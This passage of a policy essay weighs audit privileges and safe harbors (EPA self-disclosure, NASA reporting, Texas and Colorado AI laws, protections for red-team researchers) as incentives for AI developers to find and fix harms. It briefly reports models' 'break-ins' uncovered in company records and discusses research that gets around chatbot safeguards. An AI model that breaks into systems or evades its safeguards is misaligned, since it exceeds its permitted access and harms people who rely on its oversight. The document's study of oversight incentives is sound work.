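One explanation is that companies already had enough reason to audit. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of the companies that audited themselves said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did. Another explanation is that the privileges were weak. A plant manager who worried about the EPA or a federal lawsuit gained little from a state privilege, so the survey can't show what a reliable national privilege would do.

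More auditing might not have improved compliance much either. Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford (2011) studied plants in Michigan, a state with an audit privilege, and found that audits had no significant long-term effect on compliance with hazardous waste rules. Plants choose whether to audit, which makes the effect hard to isolate. These audits also mostly check for violations of known rules. An AI developer that studies a new harm may learn something no inspector would have found, so the environmental results are only a rough guide for AI.

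### Would a privilege make AI research more candid?

The best argument for a privilege is that some companies already make their research worse to keep the findings secret, as the missing breach reports and Meta's edited slides suggest. With a reliable privilege, staff could record a bad result plainly and send it to the people able to act on it. The developer in the earlier example, which avoided testing because a jury might punish it for a partial fix, would also have less to fear.

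But a privilege can increase harm when liability depends on what a company knew. Suppose the developer that is liable only for known, unfixed hazards runs the test for commercial reasons and finds the hazard. Normally it would pay for the fix to avoid damages. But if the test report is the victims' only proof that the developer knew, and a privilege keeps the report out of court, the developer can skip the fix and pay nothing. The victims then suffer harm of 100 instead of 20. The privilege also wouldn't give other developers a reason to start testing, because under this rule they already owe nothing for hazards they don't know about.

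Another danger is that an AI developer could label its tests self-criticism as easily as UBS employees called their emails privileged. The label would often be accurate, because looking for faults in a model is a normal part of building one. A broad privilege could therefore cover most of what a developer knows about its products' dangers. The lending rule limits this by protecting only tests designed and used to check compliance with a particular law, and few AI safety tests have such a narrow purpose.

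A privilege that ends when a company publishes its results would also discourage publication. AI developers now report many of their models' faults in system cards without that protection. Under a rule like the one for lending, a developer could protect the same findings by keeping them to itself. Users and outside researchers would then learn less, even if the developer learned slightly more.

### Narrower protections

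Some courts have protected opinions but not data. Foley's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?*, a law firm's case for using the privilege, cites a decision that shielded the analysis and recommendations in an Amtrak accident report. Another decision protected a company's investigative files, except for basic facts such as the date and place of the accident. Such protection would help an engineer who wants to speculate in writing about what might go wrong. It would protect the loneliness trial less, because a plaintiff's expert could recalculate the damaging result from the raw data.

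Protection could instead depend on fixing the fault. The developer in the example, which is liable only for known, unfixed hazards, would then have a reason to pay for the fix again. Lenders already face such a condition. If a test shows that a violation is more likely than not, they must address its cause and effects, and a judge can examine the results privately to decide whether they have done enough.

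However, an AI developer may be unable to remove the harm completely. A statute could require the developer to make every reasonable fix and warn users about the remaining danger, but it would have to ensure that the warning didn't end the privilege. The CFPB's commentary has a similar exception, under which a lender's offer of credit to someone it had turned down doesn't by itself count as disclosing its results.

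A company could also earn protection for a study by sharing it with a regulator. In 1980 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to apply the self-critical analysis privilege against the Federal Trade Commission, and a statute could similarly let regulators read a study while keeping it from private plaintiffs. The lending rule discourages such sharing because a lender that voluntarily gives its results to an agency loses the privilege. Strauss and colleagues' proposal to limit the liability of AI companies that share data with researchers is closer to the patient-safety law, because it rewards companies for letting outsiders learn from their records. Under either approach, victims depend on someone else to act on the information.

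Another possibility is to let victims see the study but limit what they can use it to prove. In federal court, a plaintiff already can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, but may use it for other purposes, such as showing that the repair was feasible if the company denies it. A similar rule could let an injured user rely on a developer's study to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, but not to obtain punitive damages if the developer had responded reasonably to the findings.

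In the earlier example, the risk of a punitive award made testing and fixing cost 5.5 on average, compared with 5 for not testing. If juries that rejected the fix could award only ordinary compensation, the 5.5 would fall to 3.5. The developer would then run the test, and victims would keep their evidence. But a judge would have to decide whether the developer's response was reasonable, and the developer can't be sure of that decision when choosing whether to test.

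## Do safe harbors for good-faith research bring risks to light?

A privilege encourages research by keeping the results out of court. A safe harbor instead removes or reduces liability for those who meet stated conditions, which can include fixing a problem or reporting it to a regulator. Some safe harbors lower the penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Others protect people who report dangers to a neutral body, or outside researchers who test a company's products without its permission.

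### Lower penalties for companies that confess

Since 1996 the EPA has reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations of environmental law. Its civil penalties have two parts. One recovers the money a company saved by breaking the law, and the other, called the gravity component, punishes the company. A company that meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity component, though the EPA can still recover the savings. The EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) sets out the conditions, which the EPA still applies:

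- The company found the violation through an audit or a system for managing compliance.
- It looked voluntarily, and not because a law, permit or settlement required the monitoring.
- It told the EPA in writing within 21 days.
- It did so before regulators, a whistleblower or a plaintiff raised the problem.
- It corrected the violation and remedied any harm, usually within 60 days.
- It agreed to take steps to prevent a recurrence.
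- The facility had no similar violation in the past three years, and the violation wasn't part of a pattern across the company's sites in the past five.
- The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and didn't breach an earlier order or settlement.
- The company cooperates and doesn't hide or destroy evidence.

A company that meets every condition except the first still avoids 75% of the gravity component. The EPA also generally won't recommend prosecuting a company that qualifies, unless its officials concealed the violation or were willfully blind to it.

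The 21 days begin when anyone at the facility, from a director to an ordinary employee, has reasonable grounds to think there may be a violation. If an engineer at a refinery sees signs of an illegal leak on 1 May and tells nobody, the deadline is 22 May, even if the managers first hear about the leak in July. Managers who discourage bad news therefore risk losing the lower penalty.

### Who confesses, and to what?

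By October 1999, about 670 organizations had reported actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA considered the policy a success. But these counts don't show how serious the violations were. In the 1995 Price Waterhouse survey, more than half of the companies said they would expand their audits in return for lower penalties.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's self-audit policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17% of those the EPA found. The telephone company GTE, for example, had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites. The average proposed fine was $5,674 for a disclosed violation and $17,800 for one in the EPA's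 own administrative cases. Three large cases accounted for 1,493 of the disclosed violations, so a few companies could have distorted the result. But when they counted only the first violation in each case, paperwork violations still made up more than 70%.

The way the discount works may explain this. A company that confesses still pays back its savings, so confessing is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught exceeds the savings' share of the total fine. GTE's savings were $52,264, about 2% of the total, and the gravity component was $2.38 million. Confessing was therefore cheaper if GTE saw more than about a 2% chance that the EPA would find out. If a factory had instead saved millions by not replacing its pollution controls, and those savings made up 70% of its fine, it would gain by confessing only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 70%.

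Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest other explanations too. Paperwork violations may be cheaper to find, and a company might confess to small violations to distract the EPA from large ones. Private plaintiffs may also use a confession about emissions, but they generally can't sue over a reporting failure that the company has corrected and disclosed. The data don't show which explanation matters most. The pattern seems to have lasted, since Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) reports that over half of roughly 545 disclosures a year concerned the law on emergency planning.

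Companies seem more willing to report their own violations when they expect an inspection. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to do so if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or targeted them with a program that encouraged audits. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no such effect when it compared 551 companies that had disclosed violations with 551 whose violations had come to light without the policy. But many in the second group were probably there because an inspector had visited them, which would make it hard to detect any effect of inspections on disclosure.

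*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Regulators also scrutinized them less. A 2008 version of the study found strong evidence of these effects only at facilities with clean past records. Companies choose whether to report their violations, so some that did may have been improving anyway.

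*Client Notice EPA Memorandum* (Fish and Walkley, 2026) describes a December 2025 EPA memo that tells enforcement staff to put compliance ahead of aggressive enforcement. According to ArentFox Schiff's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*, the audit policy remains important under this approach. But if companies report their own violations mainly because they fear inspectors, gentler enforcement could lead fewer of them to report, even if the discount stays the same.

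A similar policy for AI would have treated OpenAI and Anthropic differently after last summer's break-ins. OpenAI would probably have failed the condition on independent discovery, because Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its own records, so it would have had a better claim, unless regulators considered the harm too serious.

### Why pilots report to NASA

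In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting program the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which can't punish them, took over the reports in 1976. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. Its analysts may phone the person who filed a report for details. They remove names and other identifying information before adding the report to a public database.

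FAA rules forbid the agency to use safety reports sent to NASA to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence.

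The system collects tens of thousands of reports a year, but that doesn't show how many accidents it prevents. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) cites a 2004 Government Accountability Office finding that the FAA and NASA had no formal national program for evaluating the system.

The protection goes to the person who noticed the danger, so an airline that would rather not know can't easily keep the information from NASA. Similar protection would be useful at an AI company where managers discourage bad news. However, pilots report partly to protect their licenses. An AI engineer has no license to lose and is more likely to fear being fired or sued over a confidentiality agreement. Waiving government penalties would do little for that engineer, who would need protection from the employer.

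### Incident databases for AI

AI incident laws give companies some confidentiality but no comparable waiver. California requires incident reports under SB 53 but exempts them from its public records law, and will publish only anonymized summaries. The exemption keeps the reports from journalists and competitors, but it doesn't stop an injured user from demanding the company's copy in discovery or the attorney general from seeking a penalty. The EU's AI Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but doesn't promise leniency to companies that report.

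*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for a company that insures AI, recommends several databases. Congress or regulators would require companies to disclose severe incidents, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for cyberattacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a voluntary, anonymized reporting system modeled on NASA's. Insurers would build a shared database combining public information with their customers' private data.

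Insurers have an advantage over a voluntary program because customers must tell them what happened to get a claim paid. The proposal cites the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and helped reduce deaths. That project studied closed claims, so doctors and hospitals had less to fear from sharing the details. A database of recent AI incidents would be more useful for preventing the next one, but plaintiffs might try to obtain the data while their cases were still open.

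Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation. The same proposal estimates that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of AI deployments, so a detailed report of an unusual failure might identify the developer even without naming it, particularly to a lawyer already suing the company. Removing those details would protect the developer but could leave other companies unable to check their own systems for the fault.

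### Protection for outside researchers

A developer can also learn about risks from outside researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that the leading companies' terms of service discourage their research. To test whether a chatbot will give instructions for self-harm, a researcher has to ask it for them, which the usage policy usually forbids. The company could then suspend the researcher's account or sue. The paper reports that companies had already suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

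"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" recommends two protections. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. A researcher needs both, because a promise not to sue is little help to someone who can no longer use the model.

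The technical protection is harder to design because a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits approve accounts, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Advance approval protects a project from interruption but may favor people with the right connections. Anyone can appeal, but only after being suspended.

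The evidence that researchers avoid important work is limited. It comes from informal discussions among Longpre, his coauthors and their colleagues, who describe people choosing milder topics or sharing results only with close contacts. These accounts are plausible, but they can't show how many risks went undiscovered.

A company that wants to stay ignorant has a reason to refuse researchers a safe harbor, because an outsider's report would give it actual knowledge of the danger. Longpre and colleagues point out that restricting access can help a company avoid lawsuits and bad headlines.

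Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor for security researchers to cover research on its models' vulnerabilities and academic research on their safety. Several developers also pay outsiders who find ways around their models' safeguards, but these programs cover only the faults the developer lists. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programs for other companies, published a standard promise of protection for AI researchers for its customers to adopt.

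The EU's code of practice contains the most detailed commitment. Companies that sign its safety chapter must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing models or publishing results. The evaluators must meet conditions such as not misusing private data, and the company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. But the company selects the evaluators using its own published criteria, and the code concerns systemic risks, so a psychologist who wanted to study loneliness might not qualify.

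American law offers researchers less. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors shouldn't charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind companies, and a study of bias or loneliness isn't obviously security research. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research on AI trustworthiness. It reasoned that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms rather than the copyright rule it could waive.

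### The Texas defense

Some AI statutes protect companies that find violations by testing their own systems. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* forbids certain uses of AI, such as deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under section 552.105(e), a court can't find a defendant liable if the defendant discovers its own violation through testing (including red-teaming), through users' feedback, or by following a state agency's guidelines. The protection also covers violations that a defendant discovers through an internal review, if it substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risks.

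Suppose a manager at a software company secretly sets its hiring tool to reject applicants over 55. The company's red team finds the setting in March, but the company keeps it because customers like the results. In June a rejected applicant complains on the attorney general's website.

The Act protects people from age discrimination, but unequal results alone aren't enough to prove intent. The manager's setting is much better evidence of intent. The attorney general would still have to persuade a court to attribute the manager's intent to the company, which may be easier once the company has knowingly kept the setting.

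The attorney general can demand information about the tool, including its known limitations, but must give the company 60 days' notice before suing. If the company removes the setting, documents the change and revises its policies in that time, the attorney general can't sue.

If the company misses the deadline, it faces a fine of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable, or $80,000 to $200,000 for one it doesn't. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day, so another 90 days could add $180,000 to $3.6 million.

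In its defense, the company proves that its red team found the setting in March. Section 552.105(e) doesn't require the company to have fixed or reported anything, so on a literal reading it pays nothing. *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, likewise describes a company as not liable for a violation it discovers through testing. The attorney general could reply that the Act requires courts to interpret it broadly to protect people from known risks. A court might therefore require a repair, but it would have to read that condition into the defense.

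A company that never tested would get the same 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general's notice. If it fixed the violation in time, it wouldn't need the defense. The defense therefore helps most when a company can't fix the violation or chooses not to. It is reasonable to protect a company that couldn't undo the damage but stopped the violation as soon as it could, and harder to justify protecting one that knowingly continued.

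The defense also has no effect outside the Act. The rejected applicant can't sue under the Texas law, but could sue the employer under federal age discrimination law and try to obtain the March test report in discovery. The defense is nearly irrelevant to our chatbot developer, because the Act doesn't mention loneliness and forbids encouraging self-harm only if the developer intends to do so.

### What Colorado repealed

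Colorado's 2024 AI law was stricter. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used for important decisions, and companies that used such systems had to assess them every year. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, a company could defend itself if it found and fixed a violation through feedback it had encouraged, red-teaming or similar work. To use this defense under the original bill, the company also had to follow a recognized framework for managing risk (Colorado General Assembly, 2024).

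None of this took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that Colorado repealed the law in May 2026 and replaced it with a narrower one, which begins on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI, the developer of Grok, delays it. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and let them ask for a human review. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the new law removed the duty of care, the annual assessments and the defenses. The firm considers the loss of the defenses minor because companies now have clearer duties. But Colorado has dropped both the requirement that companies look for discrimination and the reward for doing so, and left the problem to older discrimination laws.

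Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must give companies 60 days' notice and a chance to correct violations, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Shook, Hardy & Bacon adds that this applies only to civil penalties, not to court orders to stop. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that known or repeated violations don't qualify. This exception sensibly denies a second chance to a company that ignored a problem, but a company that finds a violation and is slow to fix it may also lose the 60 days, while one that never looked can still use them. The repealed defense instead encouraged companies to look for violations.

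### Immunity for a minimal search

A company could abuse a safe harbor by running a cheap test, finding little and claiming immunity for everything else. In the earlier example, a developer under strict liability paid 5 on average if it ran a proper test and fixed what it found, and 10 if it didn't look. If any test earned complete immunity, the developer would replace the proper test with a shallow one that cost 0.1. It would have no legal reason to fix anything, so the average harm would be 10, the same as if it hadn't looked.

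The result changes if the immunity covers only hazards that the developer finds and fixes. The shallow test detects the hazard one time in ten, so the developer would remain liable in the other nine cases. The shallow test would then cost the developer 9.3 on average, compared with 3 for a proper test and fix, so the developer would run the proper test. Victims would bear the harm that remained after the fix, which averages 2. A legislature could waive only punitive damages and fines and still require the company to compensate the victims, much as the EPA waives only the punitive part of its penalties.

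The existing rules differ most in what they require after someone finds a problem.

| | EPA audit policy | NASA reporting | Colorado's repealed defense | Texas defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone report it? | Yes, within 21 days | Yes, within 10 days | Not for the defense itself | No |
| Must someone fix it? | Yes, usually within 60 days | No | Yes | The text doesn't say so |
| Must the search be systematic? | For the full discount | No | The company must follow a risk framework | Only for internal reviews |
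| Does it exclude serious harm? | Yes | It excludes accidents | No | No |

Requiring companies to fix the problem answers most of the objection. Requiring them to report it lets a regulator check the repair, but may also scare companies away. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose an alternative without compulsory disclosure. If a company's own audit later helped a regulator discover a violation, the regulator would reduce the fine to offset how much the audit had raised the company's chance of being caught. A company would then lose nothing by investigating, even if it didn't want to report what it found. However, the regulator would have to estimate how likely it was to have found the violation without the audit.

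Excluding serious harm from a safe harbor prevents a company from escaping punishment for a disaster, but it also gives a company that suspects serious harm less reason to investigate. As of 2000, the EPA had never rejected a disclosure under this exclusion. An AI safe harbor could exclude only harm that occurred after the company should have acted on its findings. A developer that discovered a grave danger would then keep its protection if it promptly withdrew the product.

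No safe harbor will lead a company to look for risks if it expects to pay nothing for staying ignorant. A developer that is liable only for hazards it knows about and leaves unfixed has that expectation. Such a company might look if an inspector could find the hazard first.
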